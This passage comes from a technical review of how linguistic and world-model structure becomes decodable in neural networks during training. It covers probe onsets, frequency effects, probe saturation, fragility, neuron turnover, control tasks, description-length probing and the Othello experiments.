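During training, the speech network's vowel score rose first, then its noun score, to the extent that it rose at all, and then its syntax score. Orhan and colleagues report that each stage came after roughly ten times as much data as the one before, but they consider the order of word meaning and syntax unresolved. The noun distances measure a taxonomy, so they don't show when the network begins to treat a sequence of sounds as a word. They also don't support the theory that broad categories come first. For example, primates and rodents did not separate before dogs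 and cats. This test seems to have used the speech network, whose noun scores were poor, so it provides little evidence about text models.

The network needed far more language than a child. The vowel geometry emerged after about a billion words, or 90,000 steps, whereas children hear about ten million words in their first year. Across the levels, Orhan and colleagues put the gap at two to four orders of magnitude. But the billion words include repetitions. The recordings came from LibriSpeech, which has about 1,000 hours of audiobooks, or roughly ten million words, so the network processed about as much distinct speech as a child hears in a year, repeated around a hundred times.

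The factor of ten between stages is also hard to reconcile with the figure of a billion words. If vowels took a billion words and each of the two later stages took ten times as many as the one before, syntax would emerge at a hundred billion, but the training run ended at about six billion. The two figures must be based on different definitions of emergence, so combining them into a timetable would be misleading.

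De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) studied the missing levels in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*. They trained six networks on 831 hours of spoken Dutch and examined nine levels, from acoustics through individual speech sounds, syllables and words to dependency trees. For most levels with category labels, such as syllables and words, they measured how tightly the activations cluster by category after a linear projection. They compared the scores with those of a network trained on non-speech sounds.

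In one of the networks, most scores passed this baseline at about step 10,000, but parts of speech did so at about 25,000 and dependency trees at about 50,000. The researchers also recorded when each score reached 95% of its maximum. In four of the six networks, acoustics reached that point first, then speech sounds, syllables and words as a group, and finally parts of speech and syntax. The result supports a broad order from sound to sentence, but not a strict progression from each unit to the next. In some cases, measures of word meaning developed before the measure of word form, though subtle differences in pronunciation may have contributed to the meaning scores.

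Parts of speech become decodable late here but early in text models. A text model receives each word as one or a few ready-made tokens, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can get many labels right by memorising each word's usual one. A speech network has to recognise the word first. De Heer Kloots and colleagues also suggest that part of speech and syntax come late because both require context beyond the word. By this account, a unit becomes decodable later because the network has to take a longer stretch of signal into account, rather than because the unit is higher in a hierarchy.

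The training objective also changed the order. The other two networks learned to predict cluster labels derived from the middle layer of an earlier network instead of from the sound itself. Their levels developed more nearly in parallel, and speech sounds and syllables reached maximum decodability first. The earlier network's middle layer also encoded these structures best. This agrees with the results on artificial trees, where more abstract prediction targets removed the extra difficulty of learning high-level symbols.

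### Parts are more frequent than wholes

A part occurs at least as often as any whole that always contains it. For example, "New" occurs at least as often as "New York". The gap can be very large in speech. English has about 40 speech sounds, so at four sounds per word, each sound occurs a million times on average in ten million words. If those ten million words came from a vocabulary of 10,000, each word would occur 1,000 times on average. A network could therefore learn sounds before words just because it gets more examples of them.

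Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured how strongly frequency predicts the form in which a network encodes facts. They studied 24 relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. For each relation, they estimated a matrix *W* and a vector *b* from eight examples, so that

$$o \approx Ws + b,$$

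where *s* is a middle-layer activation for the subject ("Miles Davis") and *o* is the final activation, from which the network predicts the object ("trumpet"). They then used this approximation to edit *s* and counted how often the prediction changed to the intended object, such as "guitar".

The success of these edits correlated strongly with how often subjects and objects occurred together in the training text (*r* = 0.82). Average success exceeded 90% once the pairs in a relation had occurred together 1,097 times for GPT-J, 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 4,447 for the smaller OLMo-1B. The researchers tested eight checkpoints of each OLMo model and found that it made no difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training.

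Suppose the threshold is 2,000 joint occurrences. A pair that appears once per million tokens reaches it after 2 billion tokens, and a pair that appears once per 100 million tokens reaches it after 200 billion. If the common pair involves a part and the rare pair a whole, the part will seem to come first, but only because its pair is more frequent.

This is an extrapolation, because the thresholds apply to relations between named things and not to sounds or phrases. They are also correlations, because Merullo and colleagues did not test the effect of changing the training text. A network can also store a fact without encoding it linearly. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had occurred together 21 times on average in the training text.

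Other results suggest that frequency matters. In the BERT study, scores for determiners, pronouns, times and numbers settled early, while those for nouns and for the names of people and organisations kept rising. Any single name is rare, and new names keep appearing. Frequency can also affect accuracy through the probe's training data. Nikoulina and colleagues removed some of RoBERTa's weights and found that part-of-speech accuracy fell most for rare words. Up to a point, a word's rarity in the probe's training data mattered more than its rarity in RoBERTa's.

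But frequency can't explain every difference in timing. In Parley's artificial sentences, two groups of tokens with the same size and frequency became decodable at different times, apparently because one group was more useful for predicting the last token. To separate these influences in real language, researchers would have to compare parts and wholes of equal frequency, such as a rare word and a common phrase, and give the probe equally many examples of each.

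### Knowing that cars have wheels

A language model may store the fact that a wheel is part of a car, but this is different from encoding the part-whole structure of a sentence. In "the wheel leaned against the car", "the wheel" and "the car" are separate phrases, and the wheel may belong to another vehicle. A reader can tell that "of the dax" is part of the larger phrase "the blick of the dax" without knowing what either made-up word means. The network has to work out the structure of each sentence it processes, whereas the fact about wheels stays in its weights. None of the probes above tests such facts. Orhan and colleagues used only WordNet's "kind of" links, although WordNet also lists the parts of many objects.

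Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* They took facts about 1,000 real concepts, replaced the names with invented ones, and continued training existing language models on the altered facts. One of their five types of knowledge covers parts and wholes, including what something has, what it belongs to and what it is made of. The others cover categories, synonyms and antonyms, properties and uses, and locations.

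They asked whether learning one type of knowledge first helps with another. Let *g* be the network's average score for the correct answers after it learns a helper type and then the target type, and let *g*₀ be the score if it first trains on unrelated biographies instead. The transfer is

$$\frac{g-g_0}{|g_0|}.$$

A rise in score from 10 to 12 would be a transfer of 20%. Learning categories first raised the score for synonyms and antonyms by 64%. Part-whole facts gained relatively little from most other types. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that part-whole facts are intrinsically easier to learn.

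That is one possible reading, but part-whole facts would also gain little if they were hard to learn and the other types didn't help. The measure compares scores after training, so it doesn't show which type the network learned fastest. The networks had also learned ordinary words such as "wheel" before the experiment began, so they only had to attach a familiar part to an unfamiliar name. That is much easier than learning from scratch what a wheel is and which things have one.

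## What keeps changing after probe accuracy levels off?

Many probe curves for language models rise steeply early in training and then stay flat. In OLMo-2 1B, a linear probe can tell sentences with a morally loaded word from neutral ones with about 95% accuracy by step 4,000, and accuracy barely changes over the next 32,000 steps. Once a curve is *saturated* in this way, accuracy no longer shows what training changes. In BERT, description length and the directions that probes read kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. More recent work has looked at how much noise a probe can tolerate, which neurons respond to a property, and how sensitive the training loss is to that property.

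### Four probes for sentences

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* uses pairs of sentences that usually differ in only a word or two. It averages the activations over each sentence's tokens and fits a linear probe to the averages. The onset threshold is 70% accuracy, averaged over the network's 16 layers. The last column of the table gives the word-count baseline.

| What differs within a pair | Example | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 (%) | Word counts (%) |
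|---|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | "betrayed" / "greeted" | 1,000 | 96.0 | 86 |
| One positive or negative adjective | "excellent" / "terrible" | 2,000 | 97.6 | 80 |
| Mild words that make an act right or wrong | "lied to protect" / "lied to humiliate" | 5,000 | 76.9 | 63 |
| Grammar | "the finished report" / "finished the report" | 6,000 | 77.4 | 59 |

The onset of 5,000 comes from the average of four runs.

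The probes for single words have earlier onsets than those for combinations of words, as one would expect if networks learned parts before wholes. But the onsets also follow the last column exactly, with probes succeeding earlier when the sentences are easier to sort by their vocabulary.

The compositional moral sentences, in the third row, were meant to avoid this problem, because "protect" and "humiliate" are fairly mild words and the moral meaning depends on the rest of the sentence. But the two sentences of a pair still differ in these words. If "humiliate" appears only in the immoral versions, a classifier can identify those sentences from that word alone. Word counts alone give 63% accuracy on unseen pairs, and the probe's accuracy at its onset is 70.9%, only about 8 points higher. The later onset may therefore mean that individual words are less useful to the probe, rather than that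 the network takes longer to combine them.

The lower plateaus are also hard to interpret. Averaging over tokens discards their order, so if activations were just word vectors, "the finished report" and "finished the report" would give the probe identical inputs. The probe can distinguish them only if the network has mixed information about neighbouring words into each token's activation. A plateau at 77% could therefore reflect the limit of what this network encodes or of what survives averaging.

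### Testing on an unfamiliar construction

The compositional sentences come in four constructions, with 50 pairs each. The sentences in a pair differ morally because of a motive ("protect" or "humiliate"), a recipient (a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger), a consequence (keeping a sister "safe" or "hurt"), or a role (freeing an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner). To limit how much individual words reveal the label, the paper trains the probe on three constructions and tests it on the fourth, which shares almost no contrast words with the others. For example, learning that "humiliate" signals an immoral act doesn't directly help the probe classify the sentences about prisoners.

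On this test, the probe's accuracy rose from 55% at step 0 to 67% at step 2,000 and 78% at step 5,000, then levelled off at about 82% around step 9,000. At the end of OLMo-2's training, after about 2.2 trillion tokens, it was 84.8%, close to the 85.8% for new pairs from familiar constructions. A baseline using word counts reached only 59.8%.

This is much better evidence than the onset was that the probe relies on more than particular words. But word counts are a weak baseline, because they treat "hurt" and "humiliate" as unrelated, while a trained network can encode that both are unpleasant. A probe could learn to detect unpleasant words in the motive sentences and apply this to the consequence sentences, without combining the word with the act. The timing fits this explanation, since the probe first beats word counts at step 2,000, when the sentiment probe has its onset.

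Pleasantness can't easily explain all of the results, though. "Hungry" is less pleasant than "wealthy", yet the moral version is the one about giving bread to the hungry stranger. Accuracy was also at least 80% whichever construction the final test held out. A classifier that uses averaged word vectors would show how much the words alone contribute. A stricter test would keep all the words and change only their roles, as in "the guard protected the child from the thief" and "the guard protected the thief from the child".

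The held-out test passes 70% by step 3,000, before the probe's official onset at step 5,000. The two steps are not directly comparable because the onset is based on an average over all layers, while the information is concentrated in layers 8 to 10.

### How much noise can a probe tolerate?

Two groups of activations can move further apart without any change in the accuracy of a probe that already separates them. *Fragility* is meant to detect such changes. It adds random noise to the activations and records the level at which the probe fails. For a probe *f* fitted to the clean activations *h* of one layer, the critical noise is

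$$\sigma^* = \min\{\sigma \in S : \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on } h+\varepsilon \text{ is below } 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Each entry of ε is an independent random number with standard deviation σ. The list *S* of noise levels is 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, and a layer that passes at every level gets a score of 100. A low critical noise means the layer is fragile.

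Suppose that every activation lies on the correct side of a linear probe's boundary, at a distance δ. Only noise at right angles to the boundary matters, so the probe remains correct with probability Φ(δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability falls to 60% when σ is about 3.9δ, which is 3.9 for a distance of 1 and 7.9 for a distance of 2. In both cases the next noise level on the list is 10, so the result for a single layer can stay the same even when the distance doubles.

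In OLMo-2, the average critical noise for morally loaded words fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, while probe accuracy stayed at about 95%. At step 36,000, critical noise was 10.0 in the late layers and 1.4 in the early ones. Training appears to have made the representation more brittle, especially near the input.

Most of this pattern comes from the size of the activations. The root mean square of their entries grows roughly eightfold, from about 0.13 in early layers to about 1.0 in late ones. Multiplying every activation in a layer by eight would also multiply the distance to the boundary and the critical noise by eight, without making the sentences any easier to tell apart.

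The paper therefore rescaled the activations of each layer at each checkpoint to the same size and fitted new probes. Critical noise then hardly changed, rising from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. The ratio between late and early layers at step 36,000 fell from about 7 to about 2. Even that difference may come from the shape of the activations, because the noise is equal in all directions while the activations vary more in some directions than in others. For the compositional sentences, the raw score fell from 6.6 to 1.8 after accuracy had levelled off, but the rescaled score rose from 4.1 to 5.9. The changes after saturation were therefore mostly in the size of the activations, not in how clearly they separated the sentences.

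One difference between fine-tuned networks remains after the correction, but only barely. Starting from the checkpoint at step 1,000, each network was trained further on fables and fairy tales, on repetitive moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on Darwin's prose. Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% for all three. The network trained on moral statements was the most fragile, with a rescaled critical noise, calculated directly from the distances to the boundary, of 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The 95% interval for the difference between the networks trained on moral statements and on fables runs from 0.01 to 0.91. Networks with nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ in fragility, but one run per text is little evidence about what causes the difference.

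### Which neurons respond to a construct?

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measured how individual neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, respond to 169 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop. A neuron is one hidden unit in a layer's feedforward network, and the model has 147,456 of them.

Wilam generates one set of prompts, *A*, in which the construct has its normal role, and another set, *B*, in which the same token appears elsewhere, for example "for" in a comment. If *aᵢ* is the output of neuron *i* at that token, the neuron's entry in the *concept profile* is

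$$p_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{A}\frac{a_i-\mu_i}{s_i} \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{B}\frac{a_i-\mu_i}{s_i},$$

where *μᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on ordinary code at the same kind of position. An entry of 2 means that the neuron responds more strongly to the construct than to the token alone, by two of its usual standard deviations. Wilam draws all the prompts twice, with different names and surrounding code, and uses the disagreement between the two profiles as a measure of noise.

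A loop is a whole with several parts, and set *B* removes what the loop's first word contributes by itself. This resembles the earlier distinction between a word that contains a P and a word that begins with one. However, a network could also distinguish many of the prompts by whether "for" is in a comment or in working code.

Linear probes on the same prompts leveled off almost immediately. Their median accuracy on the model's layer activations rose from 65.3% with random weights to 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint, after 1,000 steps, or 0.2% of training. When Wilam fitted probes to the neurons instead, the median for random weights was 80.2%. Accuracy on a harder task, telling the "for" of a loop from the "for" that builds a list, also rose, from between 68% and 75% to a median of 99.9%. Because there are no checkpoints in the first 1,000 steps, these probes can't show which construct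 the model learned first.

The typical distance of a prompt from the probe's boundary rose from 13.8 at the first trained checkpoint to 16.5 after 84 billion tokens, then fell to 14.8 after 2 trillion. As with fragility, some of this change could reflect the scale of the activations.

The profiles show a larger change. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) calls the 5% of neurons with the largest entries in a construct's profile its *carriers* and follows them over 35 checkpoints. Two samples of prompts at the same checkpoint share about 84% of their carriers, so sampling noise alone produces about 16% turnover. Between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, turnover was 40 percentage points above that level after 84 billion tokens and still 30 points above it near the end of training. For all 169 constructs, the set of carriers was still changing at the last checkpoint.

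To check that the method could have detected a stable set, Wilam added artificial settling to the measured curves. The method detected more than 99% of the abrupt cases, but it detected gradual settling only before about 500 billion tokens, so the set may still settle slowly late in training.

Meanwhile, the model's predictions had stopped improving where Python's grammar largely determines the next token, such as the colon after "for x in y". Wilam could test this for 16 constructs, and the loss at most of these positions was flat after the first 4% of training. Yet removing the carriers raised the median loss more and more as training continued. Compared with removing equally many random neurons, it added 0.06 nats after 4 billion tokens, 0.25 after 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy calculated with natural logarithms.) When the neurons that had been carriers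 at 84 billion tokens were removed at the end of training, the loss rose by only 0.14 nats, which is statistically indistinguishable from the effect of removing random neurons.

The model therefore relies increasingly on whichever neurons currently respond to the construct. Accuracy curves don't show this turnover, or the turning subspaces in BERT, because a new probe is trained at every checkpoint. Of the neurons that left a set, 57% later returned to it, compared with 17% of similar neurons outside the set, so the turnover isn't completely random. It may depend on the learning rate, which was constant over these checkpoints. In a separate branch of training with a falling learning rate, turnover slowed for every construct, but the training data changed at the same time.

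### Where the training loss is sensitive

Once a probe's accuracy has leveled off, it also can't show whether training still acts on the directions the probe reads. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) developed a measure called Concept Energy to study this in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. It uses the gradient *g* of the next-token loss with respect to an activation. This gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the loss fastest.

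A linear probe's weights define *k* of the *d* dimensions of the activation space. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span them, the share of the squared gradient in those dimensions is

$$\pi = \frac{\sum \lVert U^{\top}g\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g\rVert^2}, \qquad E = \log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d}.$$

The sums run over sampled tokens. On average, *k* random dimensions would capture a share of *k*/*d*. *E* is 0 if the probe's dimensions capture that same share, and it rises by 1 each time the share doubles. Concept Energy is *E* for the real probe minus *E* for a probe fitted to a control task, in which every word type gets a random label.

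For example, a probe for 16 parts of speech uses 15 dimensions. In activations with 1,024 entries, 15 random dimensions capture about 1.5% of the squared gradient. If the real probe's dimensions capture 5.9% and the control probe's 2.9%, then *E* is 2 for the real probe and 1 for the control, and the Concept Energy is 1.

Wang and colleagues tested 12 properties, from word frequency to dependency links, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They asked whether Concept Energy peaks before decodability rises most steeply. They measured decodability as the real probe's score minus the control probe's. The table counts the properties for which Concept Energy peaked before the steepest rise, at about the same time, or after it.

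| Definition of the energy event | Pythia-410M: earlier / same / later | Pythia-1B: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest value | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total energy reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

In their main analysis, Wang and colleagues date the energy event by the first clear peak and conclude that it generally comes first. But about 45% of the curves for individual layers have more than one peak, and choosing the first one favours an early date. When the halfway point is used instead, the energy event comes first for only a third of the properties. The two events clearly reflect different things, but their order depends heavily on the definition used.

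The order is least certain for two properties of sentence structure, the length of a dependency link and a word's depth in the dependency tree. For both, the control probe scored higher than the real one at every checkpoint, since memorising a random label for each word was easier than decoding the structure.

The later peaks are more relevant to saturation. In one layer of Pythia-1B, Concept Energy for word frequency peaked early, fell, then rose again and ended high. For parts of speech, the energy in every layer peaked once, then declined but generally stayed positive. The loss can therefore stay sensitive to a probe's directions, or become sensitive to them again, long after the probe's accuracy has levelled off.

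This doesn't establish that the network uses the property, as Wang and colleagues point out. The probe's directions may also carry information that merely correlates with the label, and the loss may be sensitive to that information. Steering the network along those directions at different checkpoints would test more directly whether the network uses the property.

### How easily an onset moves

The dates of probe onsets depend on definitions too. Suppose that a probe's true accuracy after *t* thousand training steps is

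$$a(t) = 0.5 + 0.4\,\frac{t}{t+2}.$$

This invented curve starts at 50%, which is chance, and approaches 90%. It reaches 70% at step 2,000, 80% at step 6,000 and 85% at step 14,000, so the choice of threshold alone can change the onset by a factor of seven.

Probe accuracy also depends on the amount of labelled data. When Wang and colleagues fitted part-of-speech probes to a sixteenth of their data, median accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, and with a sixty-fourth it fell to 72%. The last column of the next table shows the invented curve lowered by 5 points wherever it is well above chance, which is the assumed effect of a smaller probing dataset.

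| Threshold | Checkpoints every 1,000 steps | Checkpoints every 5,000 steps | Every 1,000 steps, with less probe data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 80% | 6,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| 85% | 14,000 | 15,000 | Never |

Random error in the accuracy also moves the onset, and it does so most where the curve is flattest. An error of Δ*a* shifts the onset by roughly

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\Delta a}{a'(t)}, \qquad a'(t) = \frac{0.8}{(t+2)^2}.$$

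An error of 2.5 points moves the onset by about 500 steps at the 70% threshold, 2,000 steps at 80% and 8,000 steps at 85%. In OLMo-2, the accuracy of the compositional probe at its onset had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across the four runs. Its curve rises slowly there, which helps explain why the individual onsets were up to 3,000 steps apart. The probe for morally loaded words gained about 15 points in the first 1,000 steps, so the same error would move its onset by fewer than 200 steps.

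This particularly affects comparisons between parts and wholes, because researchers rarely have equally many labels for both. Suppose a part and a whole both follow the invented curve, but the smaller dataset for the whole lowers its probe's accuracy by 5 points. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, the part would appear to become decodable 2,000 steps before the whole at the 70% threshold, and 8,000 steps before at 80%.

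## What does it mean when linear and nonlinear probes disagree?

The measured onset can also depend on the kind of probe. When a nonlinear probe passes the threshold at a checkpoint where a linear probe fails, the nonlinear probe may have computed the property itself from simpler information, or the network may encode the property in a form that the linear probe cannot decode.

An experiment in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* shows how much a probe can compute. The task was to predict whether a subject and a verb agree in number, which is another same-or-different judgement. For each pair, 30 linear probes per word produced 60 scores, and a further probe combined them. On Pythia-410M, a weighted sum of the scores reached an AUROC of 0.755, while a probe that also multiplied two weighted sums reached 0.955. The subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the network could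 not have compared them, and the entire 20-point gain came from the probe's multiplication.

Limiting probes to weighted sums prevents this, but such probes can also miss something the network encodes, as happened with a network trained on the board game Othello.

### Random labels and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. Its control task gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might always have label 12 and "ran" label 37. A probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

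The table shows their results for part-of-speech probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and by more than 21 on the random ones, so the nonlinear probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common way to restrain probes by switching off random units during fitting, did not reliably help.

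Selectivity also depends on the activations. The linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4) on ELMo's second layer than on the first, perhaps because word identity is harder to read there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that accuracy on random labels reflects the probe alone only if the activations don't make those labels easier to learn. Its prompt-based method scored 74.5% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on the real task. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst of the probes compared, though the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

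The random labels also have to match the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from successive positions in a model's written reasoning. Because the real label depends partly on position, its control task assigns one random label to each position instead of each word. For a whole, a comparable control would assign a random label to each combination of parts. If a probe can learn these random labels, it could have learned the real whole from the parts in the same way.

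### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject selectivity as a way to choose probes. For a label *T* and an activation *R*, any probe *q* gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R),$$

where *H_q* is the probe's cross-entropy. A better probe lowers the cross-entropy and tightens the bound, so restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse. They also point out that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although learning a language involves a lot of memorisation. A lookup table with no fitted weights would do very well on the control task.

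Instead of random labels, they propose a *control function* **c**, which keeps only some of the activation's information, such as the identity of the word. The gain is

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf c(R)).$$

English part-of-speech labels have an uncertainty of 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT's activations reduced this to 0.23 bits, and the best probe on fastText vectors, which ignore context, reduced it to 0.39. The estimated gain from context was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty.

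For Turkish, BERT's activations left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the fastText vectors left only 0.23, so the estimated gain from BERT was negative. The true gain can't be negative if each activation identifies its word, as Pimentel and colleagues assume. Under that assumption, even the best of 50 probes missed information in BERT's activations. The strongest available probe may still be weak when labels are scarce.

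The two sides are partly answering different questions. Pimentel and colleagues want to know how much information a representation contains, and they accept that simple probes can show how easy it is to extract. For a training timeline, we need to measure ease of extraction, because that is mostly what training changes.

### How many labels does a probe need?

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort directly. The version of description length used in the later BERT study charges for complicated probe weights. Their other version, the *online code*, charges for labelled examples. A sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, the sender and receiver fit the same probe to all the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. Suppose there are *K* possible labels and *S* blocks, *B*₁ to *B_S*, with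 *n*₁ labels in the first. If *qᵢ* is the probe fitted to all the blocks before *Bᵢ*, and *hⱼ* is the activation that goes with label *yⱼ*, the total length is

$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j\in B_i}\log_2\frac{1}{q_i(y_j\mid h_j)}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and the first 100 take one bit each to encode. If a probe fitted to those 100 assigns a probability of 0.95 to each remaining label, the other 900 take about 67 bits. If another probe assigns only 0.6, they take about 663. The totals are about 167 and 763 bits, even if both probes would be equally accurate after training on all 1,000 labels.

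On ELMo's word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the description length was 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the real task in only two, while description length was shorter on the real task in all ten.

Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with a copy that kept the word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. The phrase task was to label a marked group of words by type, such as "noun phrase".

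| Task | Accuracy, trained / random (%) | Online code, trained / random (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 192 / 294 |
| Phrase types | 86.4 / 77.6 | 570 / 1,081 |

The code is 53% longer for the random network than for the trained one on parts of speech, and 90% longer on phrases, so training helps more with the larger units. However, the probe received the phrase's boundaries and pooled the words' activations itself. The result therefore shows that phrase types became easier to compute, which can happen without the network grouping the words.

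### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips any line of opposing discs trapped between it and another disc of the player's colour. Whether a square is occupied depends only on whether someone has played there, but the colour of its disc depends on the combined effect of many moves.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named the square of one move, so the network never received the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Games could begin with any of four opening moves, and when the researchers removed all games with one of those openings from training, the error was still only 0.02%, which rules out simple memorisation of games.

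They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error at any layer.

| Probe | Random weights (%) | Trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 20.4 |
| One hidden layer | 25.4 | 1.7 |

The nonlinear probe could not decode the board from the activations of an untrained network with random weights, so its success on the trained network depends on something that training added. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

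They also tested whether the network uses this information. They changed an activation *x* by gradient descent until the probe reported a different colour for one square:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where *B′* is the altered board, *p*(*x*) the probe's output, 𝓛 the cross-entropy and α the step size. They repeated the edit in successive layers and compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

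Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. Instead of "black" and "white", they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With the colour labels, a linear probe was 75.0% accurate and a nonlinear one 98.7%. With the new labels, a linear probe was 99.6% accurate on the same network.

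A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let *c* be 1 for black and −1 for white. Let *t* be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

$$m = ct \quad\text{and therefore}\quad c = mt.$$

Colour is the product of *m* and *t*. If the network encodes them in separate directions, a linear probe for colour fails for the same reason as in the two-slot example, but a nonlinear probe can multiply them. The 75% accuracy is consistent with this explanation. On average about half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours of the occupied ones would be right about 50% + 25% of the time. Separate linear probes for black's and white's turns should succeed even with colour labels, because *t* is constant within each group.

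Both explanations for the disagreement were therefore partly right. The network encoded the board, and the nonlinear probe converted that code into the colours the researchers wanted it to predict.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the new labels with a simpler edit, adding the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations. This lowered the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. Their untrained baseline is less convincing. Its probe was probably poorly fitted, because its accuracy of 34 to 37% is lower than always answering "empty" would give and about half of what the earlier study found.

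A linear code can also exist without affecting the output. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes decoded the board in a one-layer Othello network about as well as in the first layer of larger ones. But editing the linear code controlled the moves of a four-layer network and not those of the one-layer network.

The same mismatch of labels could arise with parts and wholes. Suppose an image network encodes whether a wheel is at the front or rear of a car, and which way the car faces. Whether the wheel appears on the left or right of the car in the photograph is then a product of those two features. A linear probe for "left wheel" would fail, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't encode the wheel's place in the car.

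### Which nonlinear probes?

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proposes that nonlinear probes should come from a family that can produce the same scores whether a network's final activations are *h* or *Ah* + *b*, where *A* is an invertible matrix. Two networks that differ in this way can still give identical outputs, because the output weights can undo the change. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, networks with identical outputs must have final activations related in this way.

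Linear probes meet this requirement, and so does the family of all polynomials up to any fixed degree. The paper proves that no other nonzero family does, provided the family is finite-dimensional and includes every weighted sum of its members. By this standard, a full quadratic probe is the natural next step after a linear one. A quadratic probe that multiplies only matching entries, such as one of the probes for same-object pairs, doesn't meet the requirement because its results depend on the choice of coordinates.

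The theorem doesn't firmly rule out probes with a hidden layer. Such a probe can absorb *A* and *b* into its first-layer weights, so it meets the condition on coordinates. It fails the other condition because the sum of two probes with 10 hidden units each may need 20. The symmetry is also proved only for a network's final layer, whereas many probes work best on middle layers. Even a principled probe can compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's representations, as the agreement experiment showed.

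The number of coefficients in a polynomial probe also grows quickly with its degree. For an activation with 768 entries and a yes-or-no property, a linear probe has 769 coefficients, a full quadratic probe has 296,065, and a full cubic probe has about 76 million. In the agreement experiment, the full quadratic probe reached only 0.872 on Pythia-410M because it overfitted, well below the probe with a single product.

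### When a linear probe succeeds

A linear probe's success is also ambiguous, because a wide enough random network makes almost any smooth property linearly decodable. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) therefore distinguishes two cases where the same probe would succeed. The probed properties may account for most of the variation in the activations, or they may be one of many things a weighted sum can extract from a rich mixture of features.

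Their main diagnostic, *reverse predictivity*, predicts the activation *h* from the properties *z*:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb E\lVert h - Wz - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert h - \mathbb E h\rVert^2}.$$

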